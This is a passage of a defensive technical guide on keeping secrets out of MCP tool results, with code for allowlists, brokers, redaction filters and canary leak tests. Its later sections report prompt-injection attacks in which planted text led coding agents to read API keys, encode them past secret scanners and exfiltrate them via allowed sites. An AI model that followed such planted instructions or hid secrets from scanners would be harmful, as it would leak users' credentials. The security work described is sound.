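| Credential broker | 0 | Make the requests that the broker permits |

### Starting a process with an allowlist

The simplest change is to give each process only the variables it needs. The shop's website uses the session-signing key, but none of the order desk's tools do. The key is there only because someone copied the website's settings. A launcher can leave it out:

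```js
import { spawn } from "node:child_process";

const allowed = ["PATH", "TZ", "RELEASE", "MAIL_FROM",
                 "DATABASE_URL", "PAYMENT_KEY", "EMAIL_TOKEN"];
const env = {};
for (const name of allowed) {
  if (name in process.env) env[name] = process.env[name];
}
spawn("node", ["order-desk.js"], { env });
```

Without the `env` option, Node.js would give the new process all of the launcher's environment variables. The option reduces the number of secrets in a dump from four to three. It also keeps any secret later added to the launcher from reaching the order desk unless someone adds its name to the list.

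The signing key is still in the launcher's environment, though, and a shell tool in the order desk could read it there if both programs run under the same account. Deleting the variable in the launcher's code doesn't help, because Linux keeps showing the environment as it was when the program started. The shop can run the order desk under a different account or in a container that can't see the launcher. It can also have the hosting platform start the order desk directly, so no launcher holds the extra secret.

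An allowlist can also include a variable that isn't a secret but gives access to one. Bernstein's *env isolation*, the documentation for a tool that runs coding agents, lists `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` among the variables that every coding agent needs. It holds the path to an SSH agent, a program that keeps a user's private keys and signs with them on request. A dump would show only the path, but a process that can reach the SSH agent can log in to other machines as that user. Many cloud tools also keep credentials in files in the user's home folder, and a process running as that user can read them whatever its environment contains.

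### What the MCP SDKs pass on by default

When a chat application starts a local MCP server, the application controls which environment variables the server gets. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the specification's page on local connections, has no rule about which ones to pass, so the default depends on the SDK.

The Python SDK passes only the environment variables on a short allowlist, then adds any that the developer supplies for that server, as the source code in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* shows. On Linux and macOS, the allowlist is `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER`. Version 2 of the TypeScript SDK also uses an allowlist when the developer supplies no environment, according to Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*.

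The C# SDK, by contrast, passes all the application's variables to the server. Its documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Transports*, warns that these may include `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `OPENAI_API_KEY`. A developer can prevent this by setting `InheritEnvironmentVariables` to `false` and supplying a list of variables. The SDK has a helper function that returns a list like the ones in the Python and TypeScript SDKs. Some servers can't start with so few variables, so the developer may have to add others, such as proxy settings or the location of a Java installation.

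Other libraries differ in which variables they pass on. The MCP adapter for LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, passes a subset unless the developer specifies an environment. Early MCP code from the Go project runs whatever command the application gives it without filtering the variables, and in Go a command inherits the whole environment unless the caller sets one.

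Passing only a short list of environment variables can cause faults that tempt developers to remove the restriction. The developer fbricon (2025) found that Continue, a coding assistant, couldn't start some MCP servers because it passed them little more than `PATH`. The proposed fix was to pass every variable, although fbricon thought `HOME` and perhaps a couple of others might be enough. Adding only those would have kept a developer's cloud keys out of the servers that Continue starts.

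These defaults matter most for servers written by strangers. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a report from the identity company Okta, cites a preliminary VirusTotal analysis that classed 8% of the MCP servers uploaded to GitHub as suspicious. Some contained code that searched prompts for secrets and sent them elsewhere. A suspicious server isn't necessarily malicious, but even a harmless server doesn't need a cloud key if it only converts dates.

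The defaults don't protect the secrets that a server needs, because someone has to supply those by name. A local GitHub server started with the Python SDK would still have the user's GitHub token in its environment. The token usually comes from the application's configuration file, so that file needs protecting too. Winterford and colleagues found that every user of the computer could read the default configuration files for Claude Desktop and the code editors Cursor and VS Code.

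### One process for each secret

The order desk has three secrets left because one process does three jobs. The shop could split it into three servers, one each for orders, email and payments, and connect the assistant to all of them. Each would have its own allowlist, so dumping one server's environment would reveal only one secret. Someone who stole the email token could send mail in the shop's name but couldn't open the database with it.

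Each of the three secrets is still in some process's environment, so an attacker who could dump every process would get them all. The split helps most when it separates secrets from risky tools. If staff need a tool that runs commands or opens attachments, it can run in a fourth process that has no secrets.

Each process also needs its own account or container so that it can't read the others' environments. By default, a program in one container can't see the processes in another. But Winterford and colleagues show that `docker inspect`, a command that displays a container's settings, printed a GitHub token that an MCP server had received through an environment variable. Any tool that can control the container software can therefore read the variables of every container on the machine, so the shop shouldn't give its tools that access.

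Many container platforms can supply a secret as a file instead of an environment variable. An environment dump then shows at most the file's path. Any code in the container that can open the file, including an unrestricted file-reading tool, can still read the secret.

### Fetching secrets from a vault

With a vault, the payments server starts without the payment key. When a tool needs the key, its handler requests it from the vault, uses it in one call to the payment company and discards it. The key is briefly in the server's memory but never in its environment. Astrix's launcher, by contrast, still puts the secret in the environment.

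The server needs a credential to log in to the vault, and that credential has to be stored somewhere too. If it is a token in an environment variable, the dump still reveals it, and an attacker who can reach the vault can use it to get the payment key. If the shop gives all three servers the same token with access to everything, splitting the secrets between them achieves very little, because a dump of any one server leads to all three secrets.

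Hosting platforms can remove the need for a stored login. *MCP01*, Microsoft's guidance on secrets for MCP servers in Azure, recommends managed identity, in which the platform gives the server an identity that other Azure services trust. If the order database runs on Azure and accepts this identity, the connection string no longer needs a password. The email and payment companies are outside Azure, so the servers that call them would use the identity to fetch each key from Azure Key Vault. A dump would then contain none of the original secrets. The vault also records who accessed it and can rotate secrets automatically.

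Microsoft also advises operators to make the vault reachable only from a private network, so that outsiders can't use it even with stolen credentials. This doesn't stop someone from using a payment key that has already leaked. It also doesn't stop hostile code on the payments server, which is inside the private network and can use the server's identity to request the key just as the proper handler does.

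The benefit also depends on the handler discarding the secret after use. Many programs fetch all their secrets at start-up and keep them in a settings object to avoid repeated calls to the vault. A `printEnv` tool wouldn't reveal these secrets, but a status tool that returns the settings object would. An error raised during the payment call could also include the key, so secrets from a vault still need the same wrappers and error handling as secrets from environment variables.

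On a laptop, the operating system's credential store can do a similar job. The MCP server from Auth0, Okta's identity service, has the user log in through OAuth and keeps the resulting credentials in the macOS Keychain until the user signs out. It selects no permissions by default, so the user must choose which to grant. An environment dump wouldn't contain these credentials, although malware running as the user might still get them.

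### Short-lived tokens with narrow rights

A stolen API key usually works until someone revokes it, whereas an OAuth access token often expires within an hour. A server gets a token by presenting a longer-lived credential, such as a client secret or a platform identity, to an authorization server, and then sends the token with its requests. The server normally keeps the token in memory, because the launcher can't update the environment of a process that is already running. A dump of the environment therefore wouldn't show the token, but it would show the client secret if the developer put that in an environment variable.

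Expiry does little against automated theft. If a 15-minute token leaks at a random point in its life, the attacker has seven and a half minutes on average, and a script can use the token within seconds. Expiry helps more when a token ends up in a log or stored transcript that someone reads a week later. Okta's tokens can also be restricted to a range of network addresses or to the client that requested them, which makes a stolen copy harder to use elsewhere.

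Narrow rights limit the damage a working credential can do, whether it is short-lived or permanent. The orders server only needs to read orders, so its database account shouldn't be able to change them. A short-lived token can still have broad rights. In the remote MCP servers that Winterford and colleagues assessed in 2025, an agent got the same access as the user who authorised it. With Atlassian's server, an administrator couldn't let agents edit wiki pages without also letting them change tickets.

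MCP's authorization rules for HTTP allow narrower tokens. A server can tell the client which scopes, or named permissions, an operation requires, and the client should request only those. Model Context Protocol specifies that if a later operation needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scope. The order desk could use one scope for looking up orders and another for sending email. The rules also forbid access tokens in the query part of a web address, so an error message that includes the full address won't leak the token.

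If the payment company offers only permanent keys, the shop can't make this change for its payment key. It can still ask for a key with fewer rights, such as one that lets the shop check a payment but not issue a refund.

### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changes

The revision mainly makes each request independent of a session. It also makes smaller changes to the credentials that a client uses to connect to a server over HTTP. Local servers should still get their credentials from the environment, and the payment key on a remote server is as exposed as before.

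Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients that work with several authorization servers to store credentials under the identity of the server that issued them and never use them with another. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, the client must register again. A compromised MCP server therefore can't get a client that follows the rule to send existing credentials to an attacker-controlled authorization server.

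A related check covers the login itself. After a user logs in, the browser returns a code that the client exchanges for an access token. The authorization server should now include its identity in that response, in a field called `iss`, and the client must compare it with the identity it recorded before the login. If they differ, the client must not send the code anywhere. Without this check, a client could be tricked into giving one server's code to another. The protection is incomplete because the client still proceeds if the field is missing and the authorization server hasn't announced support for it. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to make the field mandatory.

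The revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, in which a client registers with each authorization server and receives credentials that it has to store. The replacement is a public web document that describes the client and whose address serves as the client's ID. The older method will keep working for at least twelve months.

Without sessions, the model passes an identifier, called a handle, from one tool call to the next, and this handle may become a new secret. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that anyone who can read a handle in the conversation, or plant one there, may be able to use it as a credential. This is possible only if the server treats having the handle as proof of identity. If the order desk gave each customer's basket a handle, it should check on every call that the basket belongs to the customer making the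 request, so that a handle copied from someone else's chat would be useless.

MCP has deprecated sending log messages from the server to the client, and a server may now send them only for requests in which the client enables them. One recommended replacement for local servers is to write logs to standard error, which the client may capture and forward. If a library prints a key there, it could still end up in the application's logs.

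### Adding the secret outside the process

A vault gives a secret to the process that needs it, and hostile code in that process can take it. A credential broker avoids this by making the authenticated request itself. The email server would send its request to the broker, which adds the email token, forwards the request to the email company and returns the response. A simple broker could look like this:

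```js
import { createServer } from "node:http";
import { text } from "node:stream/consumers";

const routes = {
  "GET /account": "https://api.mail.example/account",
  "POST /send": "https://api.mail.example/send"
};

createServer(async (request, response) => {
  const url = routes[`${request.method} ${request.url}`];
  if (!url) return response.writeHead(403).end();
  try {
    const reply = await fetch(url, {
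      method: request.method,
      headers: {
        "Content-Type": "application/json",
        Authorization: `Bearer ${process.env.EMAIL_TOKEN}`
      },
      body: request.method === "POST" ? await text(request) : undefined,
      redirect: "error"
    });
    const body = await reply.text();
    response.writeHead(reply.status).end(body);
  } catch {
    response.writeHead(502).end();
  }
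}).listen("/run/mail-broker.sock");
```

The token is now in the broker's environment, in its memory and in the request to the email company. It is never in the email server, so neither a dump of that server's environment nor a copy of its whole memory would show any secrets. The broker has no MCP tools, so the model can't call one to print the broker's settings.

The broker must use a fixed list of destinations, for the same reason that `tryLogin` doesn't accept an address from the model. The destinations must also be safe. Some services have test pages that return the headers they receive, and a broker that forwarded a request to one of these pages would return the token to the email server. The broker accepts requests through a local socket, a file-like connection point that the operating system can restrict to the email server's account. The two programs need separate accounts or containers,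 or the email server could read the broker's environment.

The `emailStatus` tool needs a small change because it no longer has the token and can't check its format. Either the tool can call `GET /account` through the broker and report whether the email company accepted the token, or the broker can check the format and return a fixed word.

A database password is harder to keep out of the process, since most databases don't use HTTP and the password is part of their own login exchange. The shop could use a database proxy that logs in on the server's behalf. A small service that takes an order number and returns one record would be better for the order desk, because hostile code could request individual orders but couldn't run its own database commands. With this service and brokers for email and payments, a dump of any tool process would show none of the original four secrets.

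### Stored keys in Microsoft Security Copilot

Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff, works in a similar way. Winterford and colleagues describe how it connects to other companies' security products:

1. A plugin manifest, which is a configuration file, lists the tools that the other product offers.
2. The customer's administrator creates a credential in that product and uploads it to Microsoft, which stores it on its servers.
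3. A user writes a prompt, and Copilot selects a plugin whose manifest lists a suitable tool.
4. Copilot adds the stored credential to a request and sends it to the product. An API key goes in the header of every request.
5. The product returns data or the result of an action to Copilot.

The key doesn't need to enter the model's context at any point in this sequence. The manifest only describes tools, so the customer's machine also runs no plugin process whose environment could contain the key. The main difference from the shop's broker is that Microsoft's service both selects the tool and holds the credential, so the customer has to trust Microsoft to keep the credential separate from tool selection.

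Storing the credentials centrally didn't limit what they could access or how long they lasted. A broker hides a key from the process that uses it, but doesn't reduce what the key can do. Of the plugin manifests that Winterford and colleagues at Okta found on GitHub, 75% supported API keys, 20% supported a username and password, and only 5% supported OAuth. One key gave access to data about every device in an organisation. Okta has an interest in criticising static keys because it sells identity products, but the concern is reasonable.

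### Misuse of a permitted tool

Hostile instructions can do harm without obtaining a secret. Shen and colleagues describe an early 2025 attack that used malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one, the file redirected the assistant to another tool, which took sensitive data from private repositories. Isolating the process didn't prevent this, because the assistant already had permission to read the private data. A broker holding the GitHub token would still have added it to those requests.

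At the shop, a command in a delivery note could likewise get the model to look up other customers' orders and email them to the attacker. The broker would supply a valid email token each time, so the attack would work without the attacker ever seeing the token.

A broker can still limit the damage, because every request passes through it. It could block refunds, cap the number of emails per hour, or send only to addresses the shop has on file. These limits are ordinary code, so they hold whatever the model has read. But if an email is within the limits, the broker can't detect whether a staff member or a delivery note prompted it.

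## Redaction, approval and network limits as further barriers

The order desk can still leak a secret after the shop has rewritten its diagnostics and moved its keys. A library may put a password in an untested error message, or someone may connect another server that has its own `printEnv`. The shop can prepare for tool results that contain secrets by adding a redaction filter that masks them, an approval prompt that lets a person stop a call, and network limits that restrict where the text can go.

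### Recognising a secret by name, format or value

Django, a widely used Python web framework, replaces a setting's value with stars in its error reports if the setting's name contains any of eight strings, regardless of case. Django's *How to manage error reporting* lists the strings as `API`, `AUTH`, `TOKEN`, `KEY`, `SECRET`, `PASS`, `SIGNATURE` and `HTTP_COOKIE`.

The list has grown as people found gaps in it. An early version had only `SECRET`, `PASSWORD` and `PROFANITIES_LIST`. In *[patch] Documenting HIDDEN_SETTINGS*, the developer cmgreen described a demonstration in which the debug output appeared on a project with a setting called `REMOTE_USER_PASSWD`, which the filter didn't recognise. Someone later filed a ticket in Django's tracker complaining that the debug page masked settings but printed the environment variables they came from. The current filter also covers request metadata,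 where those variables can appear.

A filter can instead match the format of a key, such as a provider's prefix or a long random string. A third kind matches the exact values of the server's own secrets, which the server already has stored.

The table shows how each method would treat a printout of the order desk's 14 variables. In this example, the payment key and email token start with documented prefixes, the session-signing key is 64 random letters and digits with no prefix, and the database password is a phrase someone chose.

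| Method | Secrets masked | Secrets missed | Harmless settings masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django's early list of names | 0 | All four | 0 |
| Django's current list of names | 3 | `DATABASE_URL` | 0 |
| Prefixes of the two companies' keys | 2 | `DATABASE_URL`, `SESSION_KEY` | 0 |
| The same prefixes, plus any 32 letters and digits in a row | 3 | `DATABASE_URL` | 0 |
| Exact values of the four secrets | 4 | None | 0 |

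None of the methods masks a harmless setting here, but some would if the settings changed slightly. If the developer added the label `PAYMENT_KEY_VERSION`, Django's list would mask it because the name contains `KEY`. It would also mask a setting called `RAPID_SHIPPING`, which contains `API`. If the shop identified releases by their 40-character Git hash, the rule for long strings would mask the release number.

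The format filter could catch the database string with another rule for addresses that contain a username and password, but that rule would miss connection strings in other formats and passwords on their own, which have no format to match. Apiiro's study of Claude Code settings files, reported by Cybernews, found that two popular scanners mostly missed passwords typed into ordinary commands, because such passwords look like any other word.

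Django's documentation warns that it is "nearly impossible to guarantee" that no sensitive data leaks into an error report, and advises giving the reports only to trusted team members. The reports include the local variables of each function that was running. Django masks only the variables that a developer has marked as sensitive, and by default only when debug mode is off.

### An exact-value filter

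Exact matching did best on the order desk, and it takes little code:

```js
const dbPassword = new URL(process.env.DATABASE_URL).password;
const secrets = [
  process.env.DATABASE_URL, dbPassword, decodeURIComponent(dbPassword),
  process.env.PAYMENT_KEY, process.env.EMAIL_TOKEN, process.env.SESSION_KEY
].filter(Boolean);

function redact(text) {
  for (const value of secrets) {
    text = text.replaceAll(value, "[secret]");
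  }
  return text;
}
```

The database password has its own entries because an error message may include it without the rest of the connection string. The filter should run on each piece of text in every result and error before the server converts it to JSON. The conversion changes quotation marks and line breaks, so a private key that spans several lines would no longer match.

Exact matching works badly for short or common values. If the database password were `shop`, the filter would turn the sender address into `test@[secret].example`, and anyone who knew the address could work out the password. An attacker could also put guesses in a delivery note and see which one the filter masks. The shop should replace such a password with a long random one.

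The filter also misses secrets that aren't on its list, such as an access token that a service issues after login, so the code that receives the token has to add it to the list. If a credential broker holds the keys, the tool's process doesn't have the values to check for, so the broker has to filter the responses that pass through it.

### Altered and encoded text

A redaction filter compares characters, but a person or a model can recognise the same information in many forms. If someone encodes a key, splits it in two or removes a well-known part, the filter misses it, and an attacker can still restore the original. A developer can add common encodings to the filter but can't list every possible change. A filter that works by name also misses any value that appears in a sentence without its name.

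Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a test on the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in a build pipeline, an automated series of jobs, such as testing and releasing software, that starts when something changes in a code repository. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool lacked that protection and could read the pipeline's environment. Planted text led the agent to read the Anthropic API key and change it slightly before printing it. GitHub's secret scanner, which masks known key patterns, didn't detect the changed key, and a search for the exact value would also have missed it.

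According to Microsoft, the alteration also made the model less likely to refuse, because the output no longer looked like a key. The refusal and the scanner therefore failed for the same reason. A team that multiplied their separate failure rates would have underestimated the chance of both failing.

An exact-value filter between the tool and the model would probably have masked the key, because the file-reading tool returned it unaltered and only the model's output changed it. Such a filter doesn't help when the attacker can steer a shell tool, because a command can encode a secret before the tool returns anything. Redaction is most dependable on a handler like `emailStatus`, whose output format the attacker can't influence.

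### What a person sees when approving a call

Before a tool call, an application can show the user the tool's name, its description and the arguments the model filled in. For the order desk's original configuration tool, the list of arguments would be empty. The approval prompt can't show the payment key, because the tool hasn't run yet. A staff member who wants the sender address would reasonably approve the call.

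Many applications let the user open the result after the call. She may then notice the key, but by then the application has usually given it to the model and may have saved it in a transcript. An application could withhold the result from the model until she has read it. This would prevent an accidental leak if she recognised the key, though few people will read a long printout before every answer.

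Approving the outgoing step is more useful. If the assistant wants to send an email, the application can show the recipient and the full text that will leave the shop. The person approving it may well notice a payment key in a message about a late parcel, but is less likely to notice one that the model has encoded or hidden in a long web address.

Frequent prompts also make people careless. Cybernews describes developers who stop checking each command after too many interruptions. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the settings file where Claude Code stores commands that users have permanently approved. Most of these files contained no secret that Apiiro could identify, but a permanent approval is itself a risk. If a staff member permanently approves the configuration tool, a hostile delivery note can later trigger it without a prompt.

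The shop should therefore ask for approval rarely, and mainly when text is about to leave.

### Why "read-only" understates the risk

Many applications decide when to ask for approval by checking whether a tool changes anything. PolicyLayer's *get_env* applies this test to an IBM server's tool for reading environment variables. The registry rates the tool as low risk and recommends allowing it, on the principle that read-only tools are safe by default. But its explanation puts the severity at "medium rather than low" because the variables may contain API keys and credentials.

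The rating is based on little evidence, since the tool has no description and PolicyLayer inferred its purpose from its name. `get_env` might return one harmless variable or all of them. The registry covers more than 515,000 tools, so probably nobody has read every handler. An operator who follows the recommendation would let the model call this tool without an approval prompt.

Two labels would work better than a single read-only label, which doesn't indicate what the result contains or who can read it. One would show whether the tool changes anything, and the other would show the most sensitive value it can return. The order desk's original configuration tool would then be labeled both read-only and able to expose every secret, and the second label is a good reason to block it.

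### Limits on outbound connections

The order desk needs to reach its database, the payment company, the email company and the warehouse system. The shop can block every other destination with a firewall or a proxy. With that block in place, a malicious library in the server that reads the payment key can't send it directly to an attacker's machine. This protection doesn't depend on the model.

But the email company is on the list of permitted companies, so the theft through the delivery note would still work, and the firewall would detect only a normal connection. In the public chat, the reply travels through the shop's own website, so limiting the server's connections doesn't affect it.

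Even a service that only lets the agent read files can carry information out. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a record in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes this kind of flaw in Claude Code. The agent's tool for fetching web pages treated all of huggingface.co as approved, including repositories that an attacker controlled. Hugging Face counts certain requests as downloads, so an attacker could extract data through the pattern of requests without receiving any message from the agent. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

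A destination is therefore safe only if outsiders can't see any effect of the requests that reach it. This condition is hard for a large public site to meet. A broker can permit a few specific operations instead of a whole site, which leaves fewer effects to check.

### Limits on combining tools

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which an AI workflow should never have all three of these abilities:

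- processing untrusted input;
- access to sensitive systems or secrets;
- changing things or communicating with the outside.

The list closely resembles Willison's trifecta. Under this rule, the shop could keep the staff assistant's access to delivery notes and email if it removed the configuration tool. Once the model has read both a delivery note and a secret, the application can also enforce the rule by disabling the email tool until the user starts a new conversation.

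The rule depends on a correct list of what each tool can do. A reviewer might have listed Claude Code's file reader as giving access only to source code, although it could also read the pipeline's keys. For an agent that answers questions on GitHub, as for the shop's public chat, access to secrets is the only thing that can be removed. But the agent's process often holds the key it uses to call its own model, and removing that key requires changing how the agent runs.

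### Thefts from coding agents in build pipelines

Two groups of researchers tested these barriers on widely used coding agents. In April 2026, Aonan Guan and two colleagues from Johns Hopkins University published an attack called "Comment and Control", which puts hostile text in the titles, descriptions and comments submitted to GitHub repositories. In July, the security company Novee published attacks by its engineer Elad Meged on the AI companies' own repositories in their default configurations.

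These cases mainly involved agents that could run commands, and none used a diagnostic tool. They show how well the barriers work when an agent has broad powers, but they don't measure the risk from a tool like `printEnv`.

| Research | Product | What the attack obtained | Controls in place | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control | Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Safeguards in the model and prompt | Blocked one command |
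| Comment and Control | Gemini CLI Action | Gemini API key | Safeguards in the model and prompt | Added more safety instructions to the prompt |
| Comment and Control | GitHub Copilot Agent | Four credentials, including a GitHub token | Environment filter, secret scanner and network firewall | Called it a known architectural limitation |
| Novee | Claude Code | GitHub and Anthropic credentials | 23 checks on commands | Several rounds of patches |
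| Novee | Gemini CLI | Credentials | Command allowlist and environment filter | Enforced the allowlist and changed which folders it trusts |
| Novee | Codex | Control over a more privileged stage | Sandbox with protected paths | Split the work into isolated jobs |

The attack on Copilot got past three controls, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. The environment filter removed secrets from the agent's shell but left them in the process that had started the shell. The secret scanner didn't recognise the credentials after the agent had encoded them. The firewall allowed connections to GitHub because a coding agent has to upload its work there, and the agent uploaded the credentials with that work.

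Human approval didn't help much either. The attacks on the Anthropic and Google products started without any action by the victim. Copilot began work only after a person had assigned the issue to it, but that person couldn't see the hostile text because it was in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display.

Anthropic, Google and GitHub confirmed the findings and paid the researchers $100, $1,337 and $500 respectively, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic rated its vulnerability 9.4 out of 10 for severity. It also added a warning that the tool isn't protected against prompt injection and is only for trusted requests, according to mosregtoday.ru's *Университетские хакеры взломали Claude, Gemini и Copilot, а IT-гиганты промолчали*.

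Guan considered the fixes too narrow. Google's new instructions left the agent with the same tools, and Anthropic blocked one command instead of limiting the agent to the tools a security review needs. He thought the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with different text, but he didn't attempt a full bypass of the fix. GitHub's published plans for its pipelines include secrets with narrower access and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

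None of the vendors had published an advisory when Lyons (2026) reported the attack on 15 April in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*. Guan knew of users who had pinned their installation to a vulnerable version and had received no notice to upgrade. The attack doesn't reach every repository, because GitHub's default settings withhold secrets from changes that outsiders submit from their own copy of a project, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*.

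### Labels that stop being true

When a vendor fixes one route at a time, an attacker can move to another, as Meged did with Claude Code. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes three successive findings. In the first, Meged got past the checks on commands. After Anthropic removed access to the shell, he extracted secrets through commands for reading data, which the software approved automatically. He then extracted them through Hugging Face's download counts, a route that Anthropic closed in version 2.1.163.

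In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says Anthropic's patches weren't lazy and each closed the hole he had reported. He traces the recurring failure to decisions the software makes early and never checks again. One component labels a command read-only, and another publishes its output where anyone can read it. Each decision is sensible alone, but together they let an outsider read the secret.

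The Codex attack had the same structure but involved no reading command. In *Black Hat 2026*, Underhill (2026) reports that one stage of the work could write to an instruction file that a later stage loaded. OpenAI's documentation now describes that file as untrusted input.

The Gemini CLI case was simpler, because a control that operators had configured wasn't working. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) explains that the program ignored detailed command allowlists when it ran in a mode that approves actions automatically, so permitting one harmless command in effect permitted every command. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity of 10.0 and fixed it in version 0.39.1, in April. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all of Novee's findings.

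For his own audit, Meged recommends following each output to the next place that uses it. At the order desk, a reviewer would start with the configuration tool's result and check whether it goes into a reply, an email, a transcript or another tool's arguments after the model reads it.

### Which barriers the order desk should use

The exact-value filter is worth adding to all three of the shop's deployments. It takes a few lines of code and catches accidental leaks that reviews tend to miss, such as a key in an error message. A name filter is a reasonable addition for logs that contain settings the server's developer doesn't control, but neither filter makes it safe to keep a tool that prints the environment.

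The shop should also limit the server's connections to the four services it needs, mainly because this can stop malicious code that never involves the model. Requiring staff approval works well for the staff assistant's emails, as long as staff see the complete message and aren't also asked to approve every order lookup. The public chat has no staff member to approve anything, so the shop still depends on keeping secrets out of the tool results there.

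A filter can also help find leaks, because whenever it masks something, a handler has included a secret in its output. The server should record the names of the tool and the variable, without the value, and alert the developer. If the filter masks the text without leaving a record, the faulty handler will stay in place and could later return the secret in a form the filter doesn't recognise.

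## Testing the repair and responding to a leak

After rewriting the order desk's configuration tool, the shop needs to check that secrets no longer reach the model. The developer can repeat the canary test used to find exposures, replacing each secret with a different fake value, calling every tool and searching the output for those values. She also needs evidence that this test would have caught the original fault.

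### Three runs

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, studied MCP tools that can read files outside their proper folder. They planted fake credentials outside that folder and ran each server three times. An attack on the unprotected server had to return the fake credentials, an ordinary request had to work inside a sandbox, and the same attack inside the sandbox had to return no credentials. They confirmed 150 vulnerable instances this way. These leaks came through file paths rather than environment variables, but the same three runs can test the order desk's repair:

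1. Run the leak test on the old server. It should find all four canaries.
2. Use the new server normally. `emailStatus` should return the correct sender address and report that the email company accepts the token.
3. Run the leak test on the new server. It should find no canaries.

The first run checks that the test searches the right log, and the second checks that the tool doesn't pass only because it always fails.

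### Why the direct test comes first

The developer should call the tools with a test client before she involves a model. If a canary appears in a tool result, the server can leak that secret regardless of how the model behaves. If she started with the model, a clean result could mean that the tool is safe, that the model refused, or that the model never called the tool.

A direct test can take just two web requests and no language model. In OWASP's training exercise *MCP Server Environment Variable Exposure*, the first request lists a server's tools and the second calls a tool that runs commands. The response to the second request contains a planted secret.

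An experiment in *VIPER-MCP* shows that tests can miss vulnerabilities when the model writing the attacks refuses to cooperate. The researchers had language models write and refine attacks on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities. Attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini triggered vulnerabilities in 83 to 88 servers, depending on which model they targeted. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused to write attacks, and those it wrote triggered vulnerabilities in at most two of the same 130 servers.

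### Choosing canaries and inputs

A canary has to be realistic enough for the code to use it. If the canary for the email token has the wrong format, `emailStatus` will never try to log in, so the test will miss any leak in the login code. The test also needs a stand-in for the email company that can accept the token, reject it or fail to respond, because each response runs different code.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this work with a program called SandScope. The program puts different canaries in environment variables, files and tool arguments, so it can distinguish a leaked secret from input that a tool merely repeats. It then calls tools with arguments generated from their schemas and searches the parts of the response that a model is likely to see. It retested 33 servers and found canaries in the output of 12. That count combines all three sources,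 so fewer than 12 may have leaked environment variables.

SandScope also shows how an automatic test can miss a leak. It sets every true-or-false argument to true, which would turn on an optional masking setting and hide the leak. It skips tools whose names suggest side effects, such as "run" or "execute", so it could miss a shell tool that prints the whole environment. It also ignores some response fields, including those that look like a status. The researchers warn that a leak may exist even if the test finds no canary. The order desk has only a few tools, so its developer can write the inputs by hand and search complete responses.

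### A check that fails the build

The developer can run the direct test automatically whenever she builds a new version:

```js
import { canaries, inputs, startServer } from "./leak-test-setup.js";

function forms(value) {
  return [value, value.slice(0, 5), value.slice(-4),
          Buffer.from(value).toString("base64")];
}

let leaks = 0;
function search(place, text) {
  for (const [name, value] of Object.entries(canaries)) {
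    if (forms(value).some(form => text.includes(form))) {
      console.error(`${name} appeared in ${place}`);
      leaks++;
    }
  }
}

for (const services of ["working", "rejecting", "unreachable"]) {
  const server = await startServer({ canaries, services });
  const { tools } = await server.client.listTools();
  for (const { name } of tools) {
    if (!inputs[name]) throw new Error(`No test inputs for ${name}`);
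    for (const args of inputs[name]) {
      const output = await server.client
        .callTool({ name, arguments: args })
        .catch(error => ({ message: error.message, data: error.data }));
      search(name, JSON.stringify(output));
    }
  }
  search("logs", await server.stop());
}
process.exit(leaks ? 1 : 0);
```

The developer writes the setup file for her own server, and it contains the canaries and the inputs for each tool. Its `startServer` starts the production build with the canaries in place, and `stop` returns everything the server wrote to its terminal and log files. The inputs for the order lookup might be a real order number, no order number, a number that doesn't exist and a list where the tool expects text. The server restarts for each state of the outside services because `emailStatus` may store its last result for a minute.

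Exit code 1 makes the build fail. The build also fails if someone adds a tool without writing inputs for it, so no new debugging tool goes untested. The short fragments catch previews that show the start or end of a secret, but they may cause an occasional false alarm when a key starts with a common prefix. The Base64 search works only if the handler encodes the secret by itself. A server that offers resources needs a similar loop for them.

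The shop's redaction filter has to be off during this test, or it will mask the canaries and make a faulty handler look safe. The developer can test the filter separately by turning it on and calling a test-only tool that returns every canary.

Chen and colleagues recommend requiring a secret scan of the source code before publication. The shop should do that too, but a source scan can't find a secret added later. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) found live credentials that every secret scan before release had missed, in the content that 113 production web applications (5.65% of those tested) sent to browsers. Some such credentials enter when the software is built or loads its settings. Those were ordinary websites, but an MCP server can get its secrets in the same ways.

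### Testing through the model

Once the direct test shows no leaks, the developer tests the server again through the chat application, with its usual model and all its other servers connected. This covers parts the direct test leaves out, such as other servers' tools, the assistant's replies and the stored transcripts. She should include hostile chat messages and planted delivery notes, then search the replies, the arguments of every tool call, the transcripts and any memory feature for canaries.

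She should also include ordinary tasks. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 147 tasks that used several MCP servers. The files and databases contained canaries, and there was no attacker. Some tasks required copying everything, so the researchers separately analysed tasks such as writing a summary, where the model could have left the credentials out. By their measure, the models still passed credentials on in 11.5% to 41.3% of those runs.

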